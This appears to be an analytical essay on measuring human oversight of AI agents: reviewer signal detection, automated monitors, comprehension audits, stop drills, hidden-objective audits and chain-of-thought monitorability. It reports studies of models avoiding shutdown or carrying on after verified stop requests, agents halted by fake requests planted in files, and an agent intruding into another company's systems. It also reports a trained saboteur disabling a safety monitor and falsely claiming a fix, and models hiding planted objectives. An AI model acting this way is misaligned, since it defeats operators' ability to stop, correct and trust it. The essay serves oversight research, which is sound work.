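c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer can't tell defective outputs from sound ones. A positive c means that she is reluctant to reject.

The table adds a third reviewer, who is as perceptive as the careful one but rejects outputs on weaker suspicion.

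| | Careful | Random | Careful but stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs rejected | 50 | 50 | 102 |
| Defects caught | 40 | 2.5 | 47 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 10 | 47.5 | 55 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.1% | 5% | 5.8% |
| d′ | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| c | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0 |

The stricter reviewer overrides the AI twice as often as the careful one but is no better at telling defective outputs from sound ones. She catches 7 more defects and rejects 45 more sound outputs. Her strictness is worthwhile if a missed defect does more than about six times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is likely for changes to a payment system and unlikely for the wording of an internal memo.

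Companies therefore shouldn't set a target for the override rate, which may rightly fall as models improve. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people advised by an AI, and finds that accepting more advice improves their results when the AI is more accurate than they are, but can hurt when it is less accurate. Software design can also shift a person's threshold without changing overall accuracy or how often they agree with the AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) calls this a hidden bias, and finds that expertise in the subject did not protect people from it.

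Results also depend on what counts as an override. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants oversaw an agent by watching a recording of it using a computer. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement. This is practical for an experiment, but a participant who had stopped paying attention would count as approving everything.

Signal detection is hard to use at work mainly because nobody knows how many defects there are. A company can add known defects to the queue, or give the same outputs to two reviewers who don't see each other's decisions. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 defects and the second finds 30, including 24 of the first reviewer's 40, or 60%. If she also caught 60% of all defects, there are about 50 in total (30 ÷ 0.6). The estimate will be too low if some defects are hard for everyone to see, because both reviewers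 will miss them.

### Anthropic's monitors

AI companies now run so many agents that people can review only a tiny part of what the agents do. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000.

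A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. It flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers, as Business Today reports. At a billion decisions a month, or about 230 million a week, that is roughly one case for every 4.5 million decisions. Engineers at Anthropic also look at the agents' work in the course of their own, but the ratio gives a sense of how much the company relies on its automated monitors to choose what people see.

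A low block rate is what one would expect from well-behaved agents. It is also what one would expect from a weak monitor, because the block rate depends on how often agents attempt something harmful as well as on how many attempts the monitor recognises:

block rate = share of harmful actions × hit rate + share of harmless actions × false-alarm rate

One block in 47,000 decisions is about 21 per million. Suppose one company's agents attempt 20 harmful actions per million decisions, and its monitor blocks 19 of them along with 2 harmless actions. That makes 21 blocks, and one harmful action gets through. Suppose a second company's agents attempt 2,000 harmful actions per million decisions, and its monitor blocks only 1% of them, or 20, along with one harmless action. That also makes 21 blocks, but 1,980 harmful actions get through. Over a billion decisions, the first company would miss about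 1,000 harmful actions and the second nearly two million.

The block rate does show that the monitor hardly ever interferes with the agents. Even if every block was a mistake, it stopped only about one harmless action in 47,000. It is hard to keep false alarms this rare and still catch most harmful actions. A monitor with the careful reviewer's d′ of 3.1 would catch only about 17% of harmful actions if its threshold allowed one false alarm in 47,000. To catch 80%, it would need a d′ of about 4.9. The bell curves are a rough guide at such extremes, and some harmful actions, such as deleting a whole database, should be very easy to recognise. Still, when a monitor blocks so few actions, good evidence is needed that it isn't missing harmful ones.

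A company could get some evidence of whether human review catches errors by planting violations and measuring how many reviewers detect. The same method can correct a count of incidents for those that were missed. Chan and colleagues propose it as their Metric 3, oversight red-teaming, with a separate detection rate for each type of task. An agent instructed to break rules may behave differently from one that misbehaves unprompted, so reviewers may catch planted violations at a different rate from real ones.

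Anthropic has published figures closer to a hit rate for a different monitor, which looks for harmful activity in users' conversations. After answering a user, Claude writes a short assessment of whether the conversation was safe. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Claude Fable 5 identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

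These figures are more useful than a block rate alone, but they compare one automated system with another. If the expensive classifier finds only 80% of harmful conversations and Claude's assessments find none of the rest, the true hit rate is 62% instead of 78%.

Even a false-positive rate of 1% can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and that the system wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would correctly flag 780 conversations and wrongly flag 9,990, so about 93% of the flags would be mistakes. If people reviewed every flag, they would spend most of their time dismissing false alarms and might well begin to dismiss real ones. Passing on only the most serious cases, as Anthropic does with its agents, avoids this problem, but then nobody may look at a serious case that the system ranked too low. A company could track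 such misses by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the system didn't pass on.

### Whether review by AI counts as human control

AI systems already do much of the reviewing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on pull requests containing bugs that people had later confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they had found only after merging. Both figures count a bug as caught if it appeared among the reviewer's top five comments, even if the other four were useless.

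The 64.2% result matters more to people who want AI to support human review, because these bugs had got past whatever checks came before the merge. But the benchmark can include only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it doesn't measure how well AI reviewers catch bugs that everyone has missed.

AI reviewers' performance depends heavily on the type of error. In experiments reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. Other bugs were wrong only by the conventions of a profession, such as a flat tax rate where the law uses brackets. Claude's detection rate for these ranged from 0% to 100%. One function estimated interest rates by the wrong method, and in all five runs Claude criticized something else and said the method was correct. A human programmer who knew nothing about finance might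 have made the same mistake, but a company can ask an accountant to check.

An AI can even find faults in its own work. For *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave AI models 89 pieces of code that the same models had written and that provably contained security flaws. The models recognised 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. The test included no secure code, so it did not measure how often the models raise false alarms, and a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

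Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The AI suggestions they adopted tended to increase the code's length and complexity more than the human ones did. The low adoption rate is ambiguous in the same way as an override rate, since developers may be rejecting bad advice or ignoring good advice.

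AI reviewers may also give in to authority. In *Source-Dependent Deference*, agents received a false finding after correctly answering a question about a medical image. They abandoned their correct answers far more often when the finding came as a quotation from a radiologist than when it came from a software tool. This was a pilot study in one field, but if the same happens in code review, an AI reviewer might drop a valid objection after reading that a senior engineer had approved the change.

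Even very good AI review may not count as human control. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that technology may support. By that definition, an AI reviewer can help a person oversee a system but cannot replace her. If one AI writes the code, another approves it, and no person looks at the code or the review, the company may have an excellent quality check, but it doesn't have human oversight in this sense.

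One argument for counting AI review is that no group of people could read a billion decisions a month, so rejecting automated review would mean leaving nearly all of them unchecked or running far fewer agents. People can also exercise control without seeing each case, by deciding what the AI reviewer should look for, setting its threshold, handling the cases it passes on, and replacing it if it performs badly. Gaube and colleagues themselves include a systemic layer of oversight, in which developers watch a system's results over many tasks and redesign it when necessary.

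Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, puts numbers on what an organisation gains and loses through review. Suppose an agent gets a share s of its outputs right, and a reviewer who sees everything catches and corrects a share k of its errors. Then the share of correct outputs after review is

s + (1 − s) × k

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 66.7% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the final outputs are correct. He calls the ratio of the final accuracy to the agent's own accuracy the masking index, which here is 90/66.7, or 1.35. Anyone who judges the agent by the final outputs will overestimate its accuracy by 35%.

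Masking is most dangerous when the agent gets worse. Suppose an agent's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% while its reviewer catches 90% of errors. Final accuracy drops only from 98% to 96%. A manager who sees only the final figures might reasonably give the agent more authority, even though it now makes twice as many mistakes. If she also removes the reviewer to save money, 40% of outputs will be wrong.

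Cutting back on review isn't a solution, because quality may depend on it. Azevedo also calculates the smallest share of outputs that a reviewer must check to reach a quality target p:

share to review = (p − s) ÷ [(1 − s) × k]

Suppose an agent is right 55% of the time, a human reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, and a company wants 80% of its final outputs to be correct. The company would need to have 85% of all outputs reviewed. If it has only enough people to check 20%, about 61% of final outputs will be correct. An AI reviewer with the same catch rate could check everything and raise that to 84%, which meets the target. But this would also hide more of the agent's weakness, and the company would have to trust an AI's judgement about which outputs were wrong.

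The formulas ignore false alarms and assume that the reviewer's catch rate stays the same. The second assumption is doubtful if the agent and the reviewer run on the same model, because they may share blind spots. An update that makes the agent worse at some kind of problem could also make the reviewer worse at catching the resulting errors. The final outputs would then get worse while the reviewer reported fewer errors than before.

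To address masking, Azevedo proposes keeping separate records of the agent's original output and the corrected version, and deciding how much authority to give the agent based on the original alone. This works equally well for human and AI reviewers, but if the reviewer is an AI, a person also has to check the corrections, because otherwise the record of the agent's ability depends on an AI's judgment.

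Review by AI can reasonably count as part of human control if people choose its standard, test its results against their own judgement and can overrule it. Published figures should still report it separately from human review, because "100% coverage" could mean that people read everything, or that an AI read everything and people read 50 cases a week.

Engineers could test an AI reviewer by judging a random sample of an agent's outputs before they see the reviewer's comments. If the engineers are good at finding defects, the sample will show how often the agent is right before anyone corrects it and how many of its errors the AI reviewer misses. Judging the outputs themselves would also keep the engineers in practice. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then for a similar reason.

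## Whether people understand the work and can stop it

An engineer can approve a correct change to a program without understanding it, especially if an AI reviewer has already checked it. This may do no harm until the program fails and she has to work out why. Automation levels don't record whether people understand the work they approve. At AL4, a person supervises the work and approves the result, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the definition doesn't require that person to understand the work. The paper proposes questioning supervisors to find out whether they do.

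### Comprehension audits

A comprehension audit resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. Auditors choose a piece of research at an AI company, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. They study the code, the results and the records of decisions, and then question the people who directed the work and accepted its results. Those people have to answer questions about all of it, even if AI agents wrote most of the code.

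No single person has to know everything. For each important aspect, at least one of the people in the room has to give an adequate answer. The standard depends on the topic:

| Topic | Required knowledge |
|---|---|
| Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the reasons for decisions along the way | Deep understanding |
| Key findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity |
| Why a trained model behaves as it does | No more than experts in the field generally have |

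The auditors don't tell a team that they have chosen its work until they schedule the meeting. The meeting follows too soon for the team to learn what it doesn't already know, and it lasts about 90 minutes. Participants may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers, and they must disclose anything they didn't learn until after they finished the work.

The auditors then give one of three grades. A pass may come with optional advice. A conditional pass means the team has a gap in a less important area and a deadline for closing it. A team fails if it has a single critical gap or a pattern of weak answers on an important part of the work. After a failure, the company pauses development of that work and any release that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the team shows the auditors that it has closed the gap. The same restrictions apply if the team doesn't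 meet the auditors in time. If a department keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a failure with an invented team that has built a tool for training many versions of a model, scoring them and sending the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. An auditor asks what happens to a training run that ends early. The team leader says the tool leaves it out of the ranking, but a colleague checks the code and finds that the tool fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could come first. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails, even though it reviewed every change and gave good answers about the overall design.

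In a second invented case, an engineer passes the audit even though she ignored an odd test result for poor reasons and never found its cause. She knew about the result, could name its likely causes, and understood the flaw in her analysis when the auditor asked about it. The audit is meant to detect ignorance of the work, and engineers who only show bad judgement receive advice.

The number of audits a company needs depends on how common failures are. If a share f of all its work would fail, n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure with probability

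1 − (1 − f)^n

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. A modest programme of random audits could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but would probably miss one dangerous gap. Auditors can improve the odds by also choosing work with warning signs, such as work from a team that has tripled its output while writing fewer review comments per line.

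### Human review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for such warning signs in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI tools. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace.

People other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests without AI traces, roughly the same share as in 2024. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for those with AI traces, but this difference disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share fell from about 50% to below 30%, though it fell less in projects that were active throughout.

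The number of review comments per thousand lines of code fell more sharply. By June 2026 it was at 36% of its 2024 level for pull requests with AI traces and 46% for the others. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers are less attentive. But the typical regular contributor was also submitting 2.8 times as much code as in 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, that increase alone would have cut the rate to about 36% of its 2024 level. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as ever and falling behind. Each line gets less discussion in either case, although comment counts don't measure how much anyone understood.

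### Objections to the audits

One objection is that audits are expensive. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would occupy two auditors full-time for three months, taking about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting the auditors' introduction to the company. That is about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, which a large AI company can easily afford. Finding independent auditors with enough expertise may be harder than paying them, and auditors who depend on the company for access or income have a reason to be lenient.

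Teams might also coach each other for the meeting. Short notice and unscripted follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors can compare the answers with records made during the work. Some preparation would be welcome, because a team that studies all its code in case of an audit gains the understanding the audit is meant to ensure. Preparation is a problem when a team waits for the auditors to announce which piece they have chosen and then studies only that piece.

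A third objection is that experts never understood whole systems. Large programs were too big for any one engineer to understand fully long before AI wrote code. The audits allow for this by covering one piece of work at a time, with colleagues able to answer for different parts. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody fully knows. This makes the standard achievable, but a team could pass with excellent answers about its code and still have trained a dangerous model.

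Also, no study has established that teams that pass the audits make fewer mistakes or catch more of them. Bodkin and colleagues concede that a pilot that found no gaps couldn't show whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors asked the wrong questions. A company could check whether the audit is too easy by seeing if a few engineers who had no part in the work could pass it after one day of preparation.

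### Measuring a stop

People who understand what has gone wrong still need to be able to stop it. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that this requires a stop button, somebody with the authority to use it, and agreement on what evidence justifies using it. Even with all of these, people may not act. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and later died. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him and a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed.

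With AI agents, pressing the button may not end the activity. An agent can start other processes and give them tasks and passwords of their own. Three measurements would show whether a stop worked:

- *Time to stop* is the time from the order to the last action by any process that the order was meant to end.
- *Completeness of revocation* is the share of delegated processes and queued jobs that have lost their authority by a given moment.
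- *Independent confirmation* is evidence that the activity has ended, from records that the agent can't alter.

Suppose an insurance company's agent starts deleting the wrong customer files, having passed part of the job to a second process. An operator orders a stop, and the interface confirms it after 5 seconds. But the second process has its own password and carries on for 14 minutes. After 10 minutes it starts on the only backup copies, and the company can never recover those files. The time to stop is 14 minutes, so

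margin = time until irreversible harm − time to stop = 10 − 14 = −4 minutes

The stop failed, although the interface showed success almost at once. At the ten-minute mark, revocation was 50% complete because one of the two processes had stopped. If 19 of 20 processes had stopped, revocation would have been 95% complete and the company would still have lost the files. A completeness figure should therefore come with a list of what the remaining processes can do. Independent confirmation could have saved the backups. If the operator had checked the storage system's own log after one minute, she would have seen that the deletions were continuing and would have had nine minutes to cancel the second password.

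Eurasia Review argues that a test should cover the whole response, including the time it takes to detect the problem and decide what to do. If the ten minutes in the example began with the first wrong deletion, and the operator needed seven to notice and decide, she would have three left to carry out the stop. The same article reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers during its July test. The full response, measured from the agents' first unsanctioned action, took longer.

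The people who can stop an agent may not be the people who run it. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face stopped them without knowing where they came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

An average stop time can hide drills that missed the limit. If nine of a company's ten drills take 2 minutes and the tenth takes 14, the average is 3.2 minutes, even though one drill exceeded the ten-minute limit. The company should publish the slowest time and the share of drills that missed the limit. Even 30 drills without a miss would show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%, by the rule of thumb that n tests without a failure put the rate below about 3/n.

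A stop can also be too broad. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't fully restore access until July. Stopping at the wrong moment can do damage too. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave records split between the old system and the new one. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely define that state.

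### Whether models comply with a shutdown request

Operators can stop an AI system without the model's cooperation, for instance by switching off the machine it runs on. They may also send the agent a message telling it to stop, and researchers have tested whether models comply.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then a message warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's instructions said to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate dropped to 2% when the instructions said shutdown took priority over everything else.

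Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. With the original instructions, the model complied with shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs. This rose to 84% when the instructions warned of a possible shutdown and told it to comply. It complied in every run when the instructions gave shutdown priority over the maths and explained how to comply, even after reading that its operators would wipe it and install a newer model. Any action other than immediately asking for the next problem counted as non-compliance, including looking through the files first.

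The Google DeepMind researchers conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. A critic replied in the comments that a model may well recognise that staying on helps it reach its goals but give more weight to an explicit instruction. Both explanations fit the results, but if the critic is right, clear instructions would prevent only the kinds of resistance that someone had anticipated and forbidden.

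Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models on more varied work. They used 50 tasks each from the programming benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' work with AI. At ten points in each task or session, they inserted one of six requests to stop, such as a plain order or a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

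Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests without signatures and hid fake requests in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Ignored or refused genuine request, signature available | Ignored or refused genuine request, no signature | Stopped for a fake request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
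| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Stopping for a fake request is also a failure of control, because an outsider could halt a company's agents by leaving a message in a file. When stop requests were unsigned, Gemini obeyed nearly all of them, whoever sent them, while Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of those from its operator. A test that used only genuine requests would have ranked Gemini far ahead of Fable 5.

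The wording affected the newer models too. On SWE-chat, they disobeyed the plain order to stop in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the cancellation notice. Qwen disobeyed the plain order in 18.2% of cases. Some models, when warned that their budget was nearly used up and then ordered to stop, took this as a reason to finish quickly. In most non-compliant replies on the two benchmarks, the models issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so a company that counted only refusals would miss most of the non-compliance.

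Unclear authority doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. In 61% of the non-compliant SWE-chat cases, the model had already verified that the signature was genuine. In some cases, the model's stated aim was to finish or submit its work first.

Thorstad gives four reasons why the earlier experiment is weak evidence that future AI systems would resist a shutdown meant to prevent a catastrophe. Nothing serious was at stake in the maths problems, it was one study of one task, most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed nearly all of it. The newer results weaken the objections about the single study and Grok 4, since failures occurred in all three settings and every model failed to comply at least occasionally. The cases with verified signatures also cast some doubt on the objection about clearer instructions. But the objection about low stakes still holds,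 because a model that ignored the request was usually trying to finish a programming task.

### From a model's reply to an organisation's stop

In the *ShutdownMod* trials, a model counted as complying if it replied that it would stop. The testers blocked its commands and had no running process to end, so the reply doesn't prove that anything would have shut down. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model would also have got a perfect score if it had persuaded its operator never to send a shutdown request.

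Low rates of non-compliance also add up across many agents, just as low violation rates add up across many completions. If each of 20 agents has an independent 1% chance of ignoring a request to stop, there is an 18% chance that at least one carries on. With 1,000 agents, about ten would carry on. Copies of one model may well make the same mistake at the same time, in which case fewer agents would usually carry on, but occasionally many would do so at once.

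A company can stop a disobedient model if it keeps an accurate list of the model's processes and can cancel all their passwords. Even an obedient model may be left running because nobody is on duty, or because the person on duty isn't sure she is allowed to stop it. An unannounced drill can reveal these problems, which shutdown-compliance tests can't detect.

Perez's study of AI incidents suggests that such problems are common. Two language models classified 1,213 reported cases of harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. That figure is probably too high for AI failures in general, since a system that somebody stops in time may never cause an incident worth reporting. Where people had an opportunity to stop a system but didn't, agents and systems that caused physical harm mostly lacked a technical means of interruption. For misinformation and economic or social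 harm, people mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority to intervene. Only seven of the 40 laws and other governance documents that Perez examined contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems.

### Taking the work back

If nobody else can do an AI system's work, managers will hesitate to stop the system even when they have good reason to. Eurasia Review recommends that operators practise essential functions without the AI, so that they never become too dependent on it to withdraw its authority.

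*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) models how decision power shifts from people to AI, and recommends that organisations benchmark their capacity to reverse the shift. This capacity includes people's expertise, the organisation's knowledge of its own workings, and the meetings and procedures through which people reach decisions together. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that people may have lost the skills by the time they need them, and that removing AI from many decision processes at once would be complex and expensive.

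There is some evidence for the loss of skills. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. The experiments concern skills that people never properly acquired, so they don't show how quickly an experienced engineer forgets what she knew, which matters more for a company that has only recently handed its work over to AI.

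Other industries test similar capacities. A fire drill measures how long people take to leave a building and whether anyone stays behind. When a company practises recovering from a computer failure, it measures how long the service is down and how much data it loses. Nuclear operators and pilots must pass knowledge exams. Bodkin and colleagues note that these exams cover machines whose principles engineers understand well, which is less true of AI.

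A drill in which people take work back from AI could measure how much work they complete, how many errors they make, and how long they can keep going. Suppose agents at an insurance company handle 1,000 claims a day, 150 of them urgent. In a day-long drill, twelve employees who know the manual procedure process 15 claims each, or 180 in total, so the company could switch off the agents and still deal with every urgent claim. A year later, two of the twelve have left, and the others are out of practice and manage only 12 each, or 120 in total. The company still has the right to switch off the agents, but doing so would now leave 30 urgent claims unprocessed every day.

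The result also depends on how the company runs the drill. Employees who know the date can look up the procedure beforehand, and almost anyone can keep up for a morning. An unannounced drill lasting several days would be a better test. It would also show whether the written procedure still works, such as whether the forms exist and employees' passwords still open the right systems.

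## What a model's reasoning and internal states show about its objectives

An AI model may pursue a different objective from the one people chose for it, even if they chose carefully and are ready to stop it. Suppose a company wants an assistant that writes good recipes. People can't taste every recipe, so the company uses a reward model, a second AI system that scores the assistant's answers during training. If the reward model scores recipes with chocolate too highly, the assistant may learn to write good recipes, or it may learn to write whatever the reward model scores highly. Its brownie recipes would be much the same in either case, but its fish soup recipes would differ, and the testers may never have requested one.

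Behavioural tests can reveal the second objective only in situations that somebody thinks to try. Researchers therefore also study a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, and its activations, which are the numbers its network computes while it processes text.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

To test whether auditors can detect a hidden objective, researchers need a model known to have one. Samuel Marks and colleagues built such a model in 2025. As *Diff Mining* (2026) describes, they gave it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then trained it to hide them. Its hidden objective was to exploit these supposed preferences. For example, it believed that reward models like chocolate in recipes, even where it is completely inappropriate, and that they prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour.

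Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and the same people can't repeat the experiment because they now know the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, tested AI agents on the same puzzle. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its activations. A single agent solved the puzzle in only 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on an early guess. AI auditors can start afresh each time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The data search and the tools for inspecting activations were key to solving the puzzle. But Anthropic had used this puzzle while developing the agents,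 so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

A success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If four independent agents each had a 13% chance of finding the objective, at least one would find it 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), but somebody would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the experiment to 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave four models per behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them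 was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Some extra tools made the agent worse. With the honesty tool, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. The agent also left a useful tool unused in two-thirds of its runs when it had to write its own texts for the model to continue.

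The training method affected the agent's success as much as the tools did. On average, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stricter training against confession. Inspecting activations helped a little with the easiest group but made results slightly worse on the models with the stricter training.

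Nobody knows which of these groups a model with a naturally acquired objective would resemble. Researchers plant behaviours with a short, narrow round of extra training, which changes only a small and fairly readable part of the network. An objective that formed gradually over all of training might be spread more widely and harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

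*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic version that Anthropic ran on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained three to sabotage its own work and kept the other two benign. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor. It made the monitor unable to detect deception, then reported that it had fixed the fault. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who performs the same role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the five models.

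The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The automated agent alone identified only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the right conversations, but it lost the evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found that evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. A company that publishes only average scores could lose the same kind of evidence.

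Anthropic hadn't trained these saboteurs to hide, and some wrote down their intentions. Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that sabotaged the company openly.

### How well a monitor can read the reasoning

A written plan to sabotage a company is easy to interpret if a monitor can see it. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from a model's written reasoning or actions what the model is doing. OpenAI measures it by giving a model a task and asking a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first one did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test:

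- *Intervention.* Testers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether this influenced the answer.
- *Process.* The task has few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- *Outcome property.* Testers can measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

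The score combines two proportions:

g-mean² = share of true cases the monitor identifies × share of false cases it correctly clears

A monitor that identifies 80% of the cheating programs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.72. Flagging every program would score zero, because it would clear none of the honest ones. Flagging programs by coin toss would score 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is only slightly better than chance.

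OpenAI runs each test with monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Monitors generally score higher when the reasoning is longer and they can read it. METR gave agents a second task to pursue alongside the official one and found that detection also depends on how strong the monitor's model is compared with the agent's.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Google DeepMind researchers Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning (legibility) and whether that reasoning contains every step needed to reach the answer (coverage). Several leading models of 2025 scored well on both. The method needs no planted hints or known cheating, so a developer can apply it to almost any output. But a model could write a clear and complete argument for an answer it had chosen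 for another reason. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a complement to tests of deliberate evasion.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* stated on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only the reasoning and monitors that saw everything both did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra.

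The main cause was that Astra wrote less reasoning, often only a little and sometimes none. Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length. Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so a monitor has less to read even on fairly hard tasks.

Length does not explain everything. In a set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, the testers' change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave reasons that appeared independent of the change. Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning would have missed evidence in the answers.

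Some of the better scores for actions are misleading too. In one test, Astra scored higher because it was worse than Sol at concealing a violation, and OpenAI found no sign that it was less inclined to try. Another difference came mainly from two cases in which the monitor misunderstood Sol's long reasoning. Monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor, so a company that changes monitors between two models can't attribute the whole change in scores to the models.

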